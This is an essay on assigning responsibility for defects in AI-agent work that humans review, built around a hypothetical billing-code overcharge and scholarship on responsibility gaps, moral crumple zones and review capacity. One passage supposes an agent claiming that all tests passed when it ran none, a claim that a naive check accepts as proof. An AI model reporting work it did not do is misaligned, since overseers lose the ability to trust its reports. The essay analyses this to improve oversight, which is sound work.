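# Responsibility for defects in AI-generated work that a human supervises

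## What it means to be responsible for a defect

When an AI system writes or revises work under a person's supervision, the person, the system and the organisations around them all contribute to the result. A defect is a fault that makes the work wrong, unsafe or unfit for its purpose, and when there is one, someone has to answer for it. Philosophers, lawyers and scholars of public administration developed most of the vocabulary for such cases long before AI systems could write software or reports. Here, a supervisor is anyone who instructs the AI system, reviews its output or approves that output for use. One person may do all of these tasks, or several people may divide them.

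Suppose Ana, a developer, tells an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools, for example to edit files and run programs) to rewrite the module that bills her company's customers. The agent changes 1,200 lines. Ben has to review them, and his manager, Carla, has given him 20 minutes, or one second per line. He approves the change. The new code contains a rounding bug that overcharges 8,000 customers by $1.50 each, $12,000 in all.

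"Who is responsible?" can mean at least five different questions in this case: who caused the defect, whose task it was to prevent it, who must explain it, who deserves blame, and who must pay. The answers differ, so two people who disagree about Ben may be answering different questions.

### Five questions in one

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Deborah Johnson reprints in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship, because his drinking led to it. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, because he was sane. The courts found him responsible, so he faced punishment and claims for the loss. Hart called these role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility.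 All four applied to the captain, but in the billing case they don't all apply to the same party.

Causation is the broadest sense of responsibility. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI systems and considers only whether someone or something was *a* cause, not which cause was the most important. It uses the NESS (Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set) test, which defines a cause as one of a group of conditions that together were enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without it. The agent meets this test because it wrote the faulty rounding, Ana because she set the task, and Ben because his approval let the code through. Carla's time limit is harder to classify. It helped cause the overcharge if Ben would have found the fault in two hours, but not if he would have missed it anyway.

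Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Ana had to give adequate instructions, Ben had to check the change to prevent the defect, and Carla had to make that check possible by allotting enough people and time. The agent had tasks too, but on Porter and colleagues' account an AI system cannot have moral or legal duties. They also propose that a duty is reasonable to give somebody if it is clear, suits the context, is within the person's abilities and support, and does not clash with the person's other duties. Unless most of the 1,200 lines were mechanical changes, such as renaming a variable, Ben could not carry out his duty in the time he had.

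Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article on European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify what he or she did. The forum, which might be a manager, an auditor, a court or a parliament, can question that account and judge it, and the actor may then face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a damaged reputation. The actor is accountable even if no consequences follow, as long as they are possible.

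Ben owes an account to Carla, Carla owes one to her superiors, and the company owes one to its customers. Owing an account does not imply wrongdoing, since Carla may accept Ben's explanation. Giving an account takes more than publishing information. If the company posts a notice about "a billing error" and takes no questions, it has disclosed the fault, but no forum has been able to question or judge anyone. Bovens also describes a "problem of many eyes," in which different forums apply different standards, so one may accept conduct that another rejects. The billing case is awkward too because Carla is Ben's forum, and the first thing he will mention is the limit she set.

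Blame requires more than any of this. Johnson gives three usual conditions: the person could understand and control their behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused the harm. Most of the argument is then about excuses. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Ben did not know about the rounding fault, but he knew how fast he had read, so his ignorance may have been negligent. Thompson also thinks that people who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose the range of options. Ben could still have refused, asked for more time, or approved the change with a note on what he had not read.

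Carla is still responsible even if nobody could have predicted a rounding fault. Thompson requires only that a person in charge should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, and a manager who allows one second per line for checking should know it. On these facts, Carla deserves more blame than Ben, and Ben deserves some if he gave no sign of how little he had checked. Ana's share depends on what she told the agent about rounding. Blaming only Ben would make him what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator who takes the blame for a system over which he had little control. If nobody met the conditions for responsibility, the case would be a responsibility gap.

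Payment follows different rules. The company owes the customers the $12,000 because their contracts are with the company, however careful or careless its staff were. Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, often works this way. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. Scholars disagree about whether liability requires a causal link. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition, whereas Johnson and *What's my role?* (2024), a study of safety-critical AI systems, allow for liability without it. The dispute doesn't affect this case, because the company itself put the faulty code into use.

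### The problem of many hands

Ana gave one instruction, Ben did one hurried review and Carla set one tight limit. Earlier, engineers at the provider, the company that supplies the AI system, trained a model that could get the rounding wrong. Each contribution looks small beside 8,000 wrong bills. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) gives the classic account of this difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it becomes hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them.

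Bovens describes four ways a forum can respond. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, which is what the customers do when they ask the company for a refund. It can hold the person at the top responsible, so that a director takes the blame in public and then deals with subordinates in private. It can treat every member as answerable for the whole, which would mean docking the entire billing team's bonus, including that of the colleague who was on leave. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers the last approach the most morally adequate, and Thompson likewise argued that the hierarchical and collective approaches distort the idea of responsibility. The individual approach also takes the most work, because somebody has to find out what each person did.

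Ben might excuse himself by saying that if he had refused, Carla would have found another reviewer to approve the change. Thompson replies that every substitute could make the same excuse, so no one would be responsible for an approval that somebody gave. He therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would have required it had there been no alternatives. He also recommends describing outcomes narrowly. It is hard to hold anyone responsible for "the overcharging of 8,000 customers", but Ben is clearly responsible for "approving billing code without checking how it rounds", and Carla for "allowing 20 minutes for 1,200 lines".

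Thompson concedes that even after every person has received a fair share of blame, the shares may add up to less than the harm. He proposes examining the organisation's design and making particular people answerable for correcting it. Then, if the 20-minute review is still in place after the first overcharge, the company will know whose failure the second one is. This is persuasive as a way to prevent repetition, but it does less for the first 8,000 customers, for whom the company's liability matters more than anyone's guilt.

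AI systems make the problem worse, as Porter and colleagues observe, because they involve many more people who influence the outcome. They also do work that a person used to do. Ten years ago a programmer would have written the faulty line, and Carla could have called that programmer into her office.

### Why the agent cannot answer for it

We can accept that the agent caused the defect. Porter and colleagues mark a machine's "decisions" and "actions" with a star to distinguish them from human ones, but accept that they can cause an incident. The other parts of responsibility, which normally follow from causation, are harder to apply to an agent.

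Only someone or something with legal personality can be a defendant in a lawsuit. *Should AI be given legal personality?*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a 2025 paper by the Law Commission of England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations that includes owning property, making contracts, and suing and being sued in one's own name. Companies have it, and the paper notes that a river in New Zealand does too, but AI systems do not. According to the law firm Freshfields, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 legal statement on AI harms started from that premise and concluded that existing English law can generally deal with such harms without a wholly new regime.

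Similarly, the agent cannot pay the $12,000 because it owns nothing. As for discipline, the company can stop using the agent and the provider can retrain it, but the agent has no wage or professional licence to lose, and the company or the provider bears the cost of either measure. According to the Legal Futures article *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Law Commission noted that punishing an AI system for a crime would require a way to impose a sanction on it.

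An agent can explain its code when Ana asks, and the explanation may help her find the fault. In Bovens's terms, this gives the forum information but falls short of accountability, because the agent faces no consequences if the explanation is wrong.

The moral case against blaming the agent is weaker than the legal one. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems are not voluntary actors because they cannot choose to act otherwise. But current models decline some requests, so this argument depends on a fairly strict definition of choice. Other philosophers argue instead that AI systems are not to blame because they lack consciousness or understanding. The company can decide whom to bill for the defect without settling this question.

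Some legislators are considering changing the legal position. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) reports that the Law Commission raised legal personality for AI systems as an option in case "liability gaps" appear, in which no person or company is liable for what a system does, though it added that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant it. The Argentine government's plan to grant AI legal personality was still a bill in late September, when Culshaw (2026) described it in *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”*. The bill would still make people liable, since an AI-run company would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*. By contrast, a Kentucky legislator wants a law confirming that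 AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

Giving an AI legal personality would not provide money to pay a claim. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners could spread an activity over many of them, each with very little capital. Someone with a $12,000 claim against a billing agent that had only $50 could recover at most $50 from it.

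### Three kinds of supervised work

Since the agent is ruled out as the responsible party, questions of responsibility concern the people around it. What anyone can expect of them depends partly on what they were able to see, which varies with how they and the AI system divide the work.

Sometimes the AI drafts and a human edits. If Ana had asked for a draft of the billing module and then worked through it herself, she would have had complete code that she had not written, with nothing to mark the lines that rest on a guess about how the company rounds. Most of the work is then checking. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang estimate that a document's creator used to put in about 80 percent of the effort and its reviewer 20, and that generative AI has roughly reversed these proportions. They say a plausible 50-page report takes 15 to 30 minutes to generate and hours to correct.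 They offer no measurements, so the figures are best taken as an impression from people who do this work.

In other cases a human drafts and the AI revises. If Ana had written the module and asked the AI system only to tidy it, she would know what every part was for. She could compare the two versions line by line, spot a changed rounding rule, and see whether a defect was already in her draft. This arrangement is the easiest to supervise as long as the revision is light. Once the system has rewritten most of the lines, nearly everything shows as changed, and Ana again has to read an unfamiliar draft. She may also be looking for neater code and so miss a line that now does something different.

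The billing case is an example of a third arrangement, in which an agent works alone and a human approves the result. Ben sees the finished changes, perhaps with test results and the agent's summary. He sees the approaches the agent abandoned and the assumptions it made only if a log exists and he has time to read it. He did not write the instruction, so he may not know what Ana wanted.

Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, begin with almost the same situation, in which an agent writes code, a developer approves it, and the change fails in use. They studied four coding agents whose providers' terms make users responsible for checking the output. When they compared those terms with the agents' documentation, they found no record in the documented workflow that would show that a user had done the checking. An approval shows that someone with the authority to approve the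 change did so, but Ben's wouldn't show how many of the 1,200 lines he had understood.

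## When a supervisor can fairly be held responsible

Many people would say that it doesn't matter how many of the 1,200 lines Ben understood. He approved the change, so the change is his, and so are the 8,000 wrong bills. The attraction of this view is that anyone can apply it without an investigation. Behind it is an argument with three premises:

1. Ben approved the change voluntarily.
2. By approving it, he took on a duty to check it.
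3. Anyone who fails in a duty to check is responsible for what follows.

To conclude that Ben is responsible for the overcharge, we also need to know that he failed to check. A defect alone doesn't show that anyone neglected a duty, because careful reviewers miss faults too. People who say "you approved it, so it is yours" tend to treat the defect itself as proof of neglect.

### Testing the approval argument

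Ben's approval was voluntary in the sense that he pressed the button himself and could have refused. But someone who signs for a sealed parcel has not knowingly accepted whatever is inside it. The argument works only if Ben knew roughly what risk he was taking and could have declined it without undue hardship. Sometimes no person approves the change at all. Farrag and Saber found that the documentation for the coding tool Cursor describes a product that evaluates a change and records the result as an approval, while Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating the change. The user's only voluntary act may have been to choose a risk threshold once, long before the change existed.

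The second premise is the most plausible of the three. Ben's colleagues ask for his approval because they rely on it. A duty to check as carefully as the risk requires, and to say so if that is impossible, is more reasonable than a duty to find every fault, which nobody could fulfil. A reviewer with too little time can still meet the more reasonable duty by writing "I read the lines that calculate totals and nothing else", because whoever releases the code then knows how little the approval covers.

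The third premise is too broad. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) makes the more modest claim that a scientist whose job is to keep a laboratory safe is a candidate for disapproval if she does that job inadequately. Whether she deserves disapproval for a particular accident is a further question. Suppose Ben skipped the check, but two careful hours of checking would not have revealed the fault. He was wrong to skip it, but the customers would have received the same bills if he had done it. The harm should also be of a kind the check was meant to prevent. If an overcharged customer crashes her car on the way to complain, the crash also follows from Ben's approval, but nobody would hold him responsible for it.

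### Five conditions for a fair judgement

A fair judgement has to consider Ben's situation as well as his approval. Control and knowledge are among the usual conditions for blame, and Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, also requires a free choice among suitable alternatives. For a supervisor it helps to spell out what this takes in practice:

- **Control:** Ben's decision makes a difference to whether the code goes into use.
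- **Knowledge:** He knows, or could find out with reasonable effort, what the change does and how it might go wrong.
- **Authority to refuse:** He can reject or delay the change, and nobody will overrule or punish him for it.
- **Competence:** He understands billing code, and the mistakes agents make in it, well enough to recognise a fault.
- **Time:** He has enough of it for the size and risk of the change.

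As Farrag and Saber point out, the EU's AI Act already requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, though the Act does not classify coding agents as high-risk. Organisations most easily forget that supervisors also need time. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) say that a person has the capacity for a decision only if they can work out, in the time available, what the change does and how it could plausibly fail. By this standard, an expert who has only one second to review each line lacks that capacity.

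Ben's blame depends on how fully he meets each condition. Failing to meet one is a poor excuse if he caused the failure himself. Hart's drunken captain could not steer properly on the night of the wreck, but he had chosen to drink. If Ben told Carla he knew billing code when he didn't, his incompetence counts against him.

### Four versions of Ben's review

Suppose Carla had given Ben two days, but he had approved the change after 20 minutes because he wanted to go home. He would meet all five conditions and deserve blame for skipping the check, and also for the overcharge if a proper check would have caught the fault. Ana's instructions were careless too, but that doesn't reduce his blame. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, adopts Michael Zimmerman's view that responsibility is not a pie, so an extra wrongdoer doesn't make the others less responsible.

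In the original case, Carla ordered Ben to finish in 20 minutes, and how much blame he deserves depends on how he used the time and what he told her. If 60 of the 1,200 lines calculate amounts of money, he could have spent 20 seconds on each of those, which is far more useful than reading from the top until time runs out. If he also told Carla that he had not read the rest, and she ordered him to approve the code anyway, he did all that anyone could reasonably ask over a $1.50 error. If the software controlled a radiation machine, he ought to refuse rather than just object.

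In another version, Ben had plenty of time and read everything, but the fault was not visible in the changed lines. One of those lines calls a function in an older file, which the agent did not change, and that function rounds every item up. Ben did not know about the fault, but he probably should have looked further. Running a few customers' bills through the old and new modules would have revealed the difference, and reviewing billing code without producing any bills is not a thorough check. If he did run that comparison, and the fault appeared only in month-end bills that he had no reason to test separately, he is not to blame.

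Finally, suppose the agent reported that all the tests had passed when it had run none. Romanchuk and Bondar describe how such a report can come to look like proof. A program searches the agent's message for the words "tests: pass" and, if it finds them, treats the change as tested, whether or not any tests were run. If Ben saw a green mark identical to the ones the company's own test server produces, he had good reason to believe it, and most of the blame belongs to whoever built that display. If he was reading the agent's own summary, and could have run the tests himself in a minute, he should have run them. He might reasonably have taken a colleague's word, since a colleague, unlike the agent, can lose their job for lying about tests.

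### The responsibility gap

A fault can get through even when Ben has done everything right. Matthias argued that with some machines, nobody else is to blame either. His argument begins with ordinary machines, which come with manuals describing what they will do. The manual lets the operator predict the machine, so control, and responsibility with it, passes from the manufacturer to the operator. If you burn down your house with a normal candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because people don't expect candles to explode.

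A machine that learns while in use upsets this arrangement because it changes the rules it follows. Matthias imagines an elevator that has adapted itself to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a missed meeting and the loss of a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Engineers cannot remove such errors either, because the elevator learns by trial and error. People often cannot supervise a learning machine, since it may have more information than they do or act too fast for them. Society is unwilling to give such machines up because simpler ones cannot do the same work. Matthias concludes that, for a growing class of harms, nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible.

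Matthias did consider having a human expert verify the machine's results and take responsibility for them, which is Ben's job. In a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer, he calls this "the trivial solution". He rejects it because the program was meant for places with no expert, and nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available to check it. That conclusion is too hasty for code, because checking a change can take much less time than writing it, so an agent may be worth having even with a reviewer. But the more carefully Ben checks, the less time the company saves, which gives Carla a standing reason to shorten his reviews.

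Ben also has an advantage over the elevator's owner. The elevator acts at once, but the agent's code isn't used until someone approves it, so Ben can read it instead of having to predict it. In supervised work, then, Matthias's argument applies mainly to faults that no reasonable check would find.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Tigard follows the philosopher Peter Strawson, who thought that our practices of holding one another responsible determine who is responsible. These practices include demanding explanations as well as blaming, so customers can ask Ben to explain himself even if it would be unfair to blame him. One worry is that a company might habitually blame its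 reviewers for everything, which would not make them guilty. Philosophers in Strawson's tradition usually answer that a reaction must also be fitting. But it is hard to say when blame is fitting without mentioning control and knowledge, which brings back Matthias's problem.

Johannes Himmelreich's reply, which Oimann and Tollon also discuss, is more useful here because he accepts that responsibility requires control. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon may not control a particular harm, but does control the risk of it. Similarly, neither Carla nor Ben could predict the rounding fault, but either could have suggested sending the new bills to 80 customers first, which would have limited the overcharge to $120.

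Missing records can look like a responsibility gap too. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of stepping in chewing gum. Somebody dropped it and deserves a reprimand, but you will never find out who. If the company has lost Ana's instruction and the agent's log, it may be unable to tell who caused the fault, but someone may still be responsible.

### Tracking and tracing

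Himmelreich's reply leaves open what kind of control is enough. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one designer or user who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

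The company's reason for having a billing module is to charge customers what they owe. An agent that tracks this reason keeps the totals correct even when Ana asks only for neater code, and stops to ask her if the rounding rule is unclear. The agent in Ben's case did neither. Tracing fails if Ana knows how the agent tends to behave but not the billing rules, Ben knows the rules but has never used the agent, and each assumes that the other will answer for the result.

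Adding an approval button does not by itself help meet either condition. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) describe the aim as systems aligned with human reasons and capacities, and no reviewer has the capacity to understand a line of unfamiliar code every second. The two conditions are more useful for comparing ways of organising a review than for judging Ben, because neither sets a level of control above which he would be to blame.

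### The moral crumple zone

People often assign blame before anyone has examined who had control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took her term from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the operator.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, and had chosen not to shut down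 the reactor. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline attributing it primarily to human error.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the automation handed control to two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours in planes that pilots mainly monitor. One of them pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. The crash killed all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots.

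Elish doesn't deny that the operators and pilots made mistakes, but she objects to judging those mistakes apart from the design, training and management behind them. She says certification standards encourage this. Under those standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, the failure is attributed to the pilot alone. A company that treats every approved change as the reviewer's own has adopted much the same rule.

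Operators aren't always blamed when a machine fails. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish explains that the technicians' only sign of a malfunction was that patients felt pain, and that months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault when the accidents became public. Ben is more open to blame than those technicians because he knew he was rushing. We can't tell from a few famous accidents how often operators are unfairly blamed, and experiments on blame are a better way to measure that.

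A later criticism of Elish's concept is that it overlooks the repair work supervisors do when nothing goes wrong. Ben might correct a tax rate, restore a safety check that the agent deleted, and send two changes back, all without any customer hearing about it. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that the reliability of supposedly autonomous systems typically depends on such hidden labour by data annotators, content moderators and junior operators on short-term contracts. If Carla sees only the faults Ben misses, she will remember him for the one defect he let through and not for the 50 he stopped. She may also credit the agent with quality that Ben supplied, which makes a 20-minute limit look reasonable. This criticism adds to Elish's account more than it refutes it, because a supervisor can do a lot of repair work and still have little control over the system.

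### The responsibility vacuum

Suppose Ben can properly check four changes in an eight-hour day. Carla then runs enough agents to produce 40 changes a day, which leaves him 12 minutes for each. Romanchuk and Bondar call this a responsibility vacuum, meaning that a decision takes effect although nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Ben has the authority but lacks the capacity, even though nobody has broken a rule.

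Romanchuk and Bondar use G for the rate at which decisions arrive and H for the rate at which a person can verify them, here 40 and 4 a day. Review works as long as G is no greater than H. Once G exceeds some multiple τ (tau) of H, they argue, verification stops guiding decisions, and reviewers approve changes based on substitutes such as passing tests. They think adding automatic tests makes this worse, because each test gives the reviewer another reassuring result but no more time to read. After an accident, the reviewer points to the test results, which may rest on the agent's own report, so investigators never reach a person who both made the decision and could understand it.

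Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data for the sudden threshold, and their examples are schematic. Ben could check four changes properly and refuse to sign the other 36, and his checking would then not collapse. He is unlikely to do this if Carla judges him by how many changes he approves, and they do assume pressure for speed in their model. They are also too pessimistic about automatic tests. A test that compares totals from the old and new modules could have caught the rounding fault without Ben reading any of the code.

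The vacuum is also only partial. Perhaps nobody can answer for each of the 40 approvals, but Carla decided to run that many agents with one reviewer, and she could have worked out that this left the reviewer 12 minutes per change. Romanchuk and Bondar propose three remedies, all of which concern decisions at her level or above. The company can slow the agents to the reviewers' pace, make someone responsible for a whole batch or system, or let the system release its own changes and accept liability for the results. Unlike Matthias's gap, which comes from the nature of learning machines, this one comes from a staffing decision that a manager can reverse.

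### The case for strict ownership

Defenders of "you approved it, so it is yours" can accept all of this and still have a good argument for a strict rule. An overcharged customer doesn't care whether Ben had 20 minutes or two days. *Responsibility Gaps* points out that when no one is accountable for a harm, victims may struggle to get compensation, or even an apology or an explanation. If a customer must first prove that five conditions held, everyone involved can try to escape responsibility by disputing any one of them. A strict rule prevents this and gives reviewers a reason to check, because they know in advance that they will have to answer for whatever they approve.

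Philosophers have defended part of this rule. Kiener uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to tell the parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that he owes them an answer because he caused the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. The answer can be short, but it should explain what happened, show that he took care and acknowledge his part in it. Kiener calls this "strict" moral answerability because it doesn't depend on fault. The driver can still avoid blame by showing that he took due care.

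On this view, Ben owes the customers an explanation in all four versions of his case. So do Ana, Carla and the provider's engineers, since Kiener holds that even a small contribution to the harm is enough. Kiener describes the difficulty with AI as an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap in responsibility. Customers with a claim for $1.50 won't question a dozen people, so the company needs to name one person to answer them. That person can be Ben, even if he did nothing wrong.

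The argument from incentives is weaker for individuals. If Ben had two days and went home early, blaming him gives him a reason to check. If Carla gave him 20 minutes, blaming him gives him a reason to refuse, which helps only if she lets him. If he could not have found the fault by any reasonable check, it mostly gives him a reason to stop reviewing billing code. Making the organisation pay works better in the last two cases, because the organisation decides how much time reviewers get and which tests run before a release. Ben may be careless if only his employer pays, but his employer can discipline him for skipping a check he had time to do, once it has established that he skipped it.

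Strict ownership therefore supports charging the organisation without proof of fault and requiring the supervisor to explain what happened, but not automatically blaming the supervisor. A company can agree to pay for defects that were nobody's fault, and customers benefit from knowing that it will. But blaming Ben means claiming that he did something wrong, and if he didn't, the claim is false even if the rule is convenient.

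## Assigning responsibility before the work begins

Much of the argument about Ben concerns questions the company could have settled before Ana typed her instruction, such as how long a proper check would take and what Ben should do if he ran out of time. Companies often leave these questions open, partly because people assume a contract or job title already covers them.

### What contracts and job titles leave open

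The provider's contract does very little to settle who inside the company is responsible for defects. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood on 12 February 2026, and found that users consistently receive both the rights to the output and responsibility for its correctness. Under OpenAI's terms, users own the output but must evaluate its accuracy, using human review where appropriate. Anthropic's consumer terms put use at the customer's own risk and cap the company's total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. Replit's terms require users to compensate Replit for losses resulting from their use of the platform. OpenAI protects business customers against some claims over output, but not if they ignored or switched off the relevant safety features.

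Treude thinks this division made sense when programmers accepted one suggestion at a time, but doubts that it suits agents that make long changes with little supervision. Developers may never notice the division, because the products rarely display these duties and many people see the terms only when they open an account. The terms also divide responsibility only between the provider and its customer, so a developer who read them in full still would not learn whether Ana, Ben or Carla has to evaluate the output.

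Executives also disagree about who answers for AI. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of chief information security officers, the executives in charge of computer security. Between 15 and 19 percent of them, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable for AI governance. Where one was, it was most often the chief information security officer in companies with revenue under $1 billion, the chief information officer in those between $1 billion and $10 billion, and a head of AI in larger ones.

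In an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they answer for systems that other people control (Davison, 2026, *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales*). *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong* (Kervin, 2026) reports that 52 percent of technology leaders hold the chief information officer accountable for agents' errors, even when someone else controls the agents. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) and *ABBYY Study Finds Healthcare Leaders Can’t Agree Who Is Responsible* (Pennic, 2026) describe similar splits among managers and healthcare leaders. Several of these surveys come from companies that sell technology or advice to the people they surveyed, and all of them record the opinions of managers and executives. They are decent evidence of confusion among leaders, but they don't measure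 how often a reviewer like Ben is blamed.

### Five steps and a table

Treude proposes attaching responsibility to particular events, such as starting a task, approving a plan and merging a change, so that nobody has to work it out after a failure. A company can do this in five steps:

1. List the decisions. Most supervised work involves six: specifying the task, generating the work, checking it, approving it, releasing it and monitoring it in use.
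2. Name one person for each decision. The same person can make several of them, but "the billing team" is not a person.
3. Confirm that this person has the authority, skill and time for it.
4. Separate whoever instructs the AI from whoever approves the result.
5. Write down when someone must stop the work or take it to a more senior person, and who that person is.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents and identified seven stages of supervision. Most of these stages fit under the six decisions, but it is easy to overlook the one in which developers turn guidance they keep repeating into reusable instructions for later tasks. Someone should be responsible for those instructions, because a wrong rounding rule in them could spoil every later change to the billing code.

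For the billing module, the company might have filled in a table like this one:

| Decision | Named person | Authority and skill | Time needed | Time allotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the task | Ana | Can set the task; must get the rounding rule from finance | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Generate the code | Ana, who runs the agent | Can stop the agent; has used it before | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
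| Check the change | Ben | Can reject it; knows billing code | 2 hours | 20 minutes |
| Approve the change | Ben | Can refuse, unless Carla overrules him | 10 minutes | None beyond the 20 above |
| Release it | Carla | Can delay the release | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Monitor the first bills | Nobody | None | 1 hour | None |

The third row would have shown the 20-minute limit before the agent started work. Carla could then have given Ben two hours, asked Ana to split the task into smaller changes, or accepted the risk in her own name. If Ben's time costs $90 an hour, the missing 100 minutes would have cost $150. Spending that much on every such change would break even if it prevented one $12,000 overcharge in 80 changes. The last row shows a second problem, which nobody had noticed because everyone was thinking about the review.

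Ben should make the estimate himself, because Carla could make the table useless by writing "20 minutes" in both columns. He also needs real power to refuse. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports experts' advice that security chiefs' authority must match their accountability, and a reviewer's must too. Whenever Carla overrules Ben, her name should go in the approval row.

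The fourth step matters because Ana is likely to see what she asked for when she reads the code, rather than what it does, and she wants the task finished. Ben reads it without those biases, but he may not know what she wanted, so she has to give him the written specification along with the code. In a one-person business, nobody else can review the code, and an automatic comparison of old and new bills is a better safeguard than a second review by the same person.

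The company should also check how its tools handle approval. Farrag and Saber found that two of the four coding tools they studied require a person to act when a change joins the main code, one only advises it, and the fourth, Cursor, can approve low-risk changes itself. With that setting, Ben's name could be in the table even though he never sees the change.

Rules about when to stop are most effective when they refer to things people can observe. If the rule is "Escalate if you are concerned", Ben has to argue with Carla about whether he is concerned enough. The company could instead tell him to stop if he has not finished in the allotted time, if the agent has changed a calculation that Ana did not ask it to change, or if any of 80 trial bills differs from the old module's result by a cent or more. The code should then not be released until the named person answers. Otherwise, a manager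 could get it released by ignoring the message.

### How much oversight a task needs

People are unlikely to fill in six rows for a change as small as a button's colour. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes a scheme for banks and other regulated businesses that grades oversight by risk. It rates each coding task on four dimensions: whether the task affects a function for which a regulator requires human oversight, how close it is to customers, how easily the company can reverse it, and how sensitive the data are. The ratings put the task in one of three tiers. In the strictest tier, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes any code and authorises the release afterwards. In the middle tier, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves the release. In the lowest tier, the code is released automatically and the company monitors it.

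Under this scheme, an agent may never approve its own code, and each tier has a list of records to keep. A type of task can move to a lighter tier only after at least 20 consecutive clean releases and with compliance staff's approval. A single anomaly moves it back up immediately.

An ordinary company's billing module would probably fall into the middle tier, because it affects customers directly but performs no function that a regulator has singled out. Ben's review already meets that tier's main requirement, since a human approved the release, so grading by risk would not have exposed the 20-minute limit. But Kang also suggests tracking review times to guard against tired or careless approval, and that might have exposed it.

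The scheme's published algorithm also has a flaw. Kang intends doubtful cases to move up a tier, but the algorithm checks for direct customer contact before doubt, so a customer-facing task with an uncertain rating stays in the middle tier. Kang estimates that graded oversight would preserve 84 to 97 percent of the speed of ungoverned agents. That range is based on assumptions, including that 60 to 80 percent of tasks need no human approval, and not on data from any company that has tried the scheme.

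The EU's AI Act applies its main oversight duties only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes helping them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign suitable overseers. Neither article sets a minimum time for a review.

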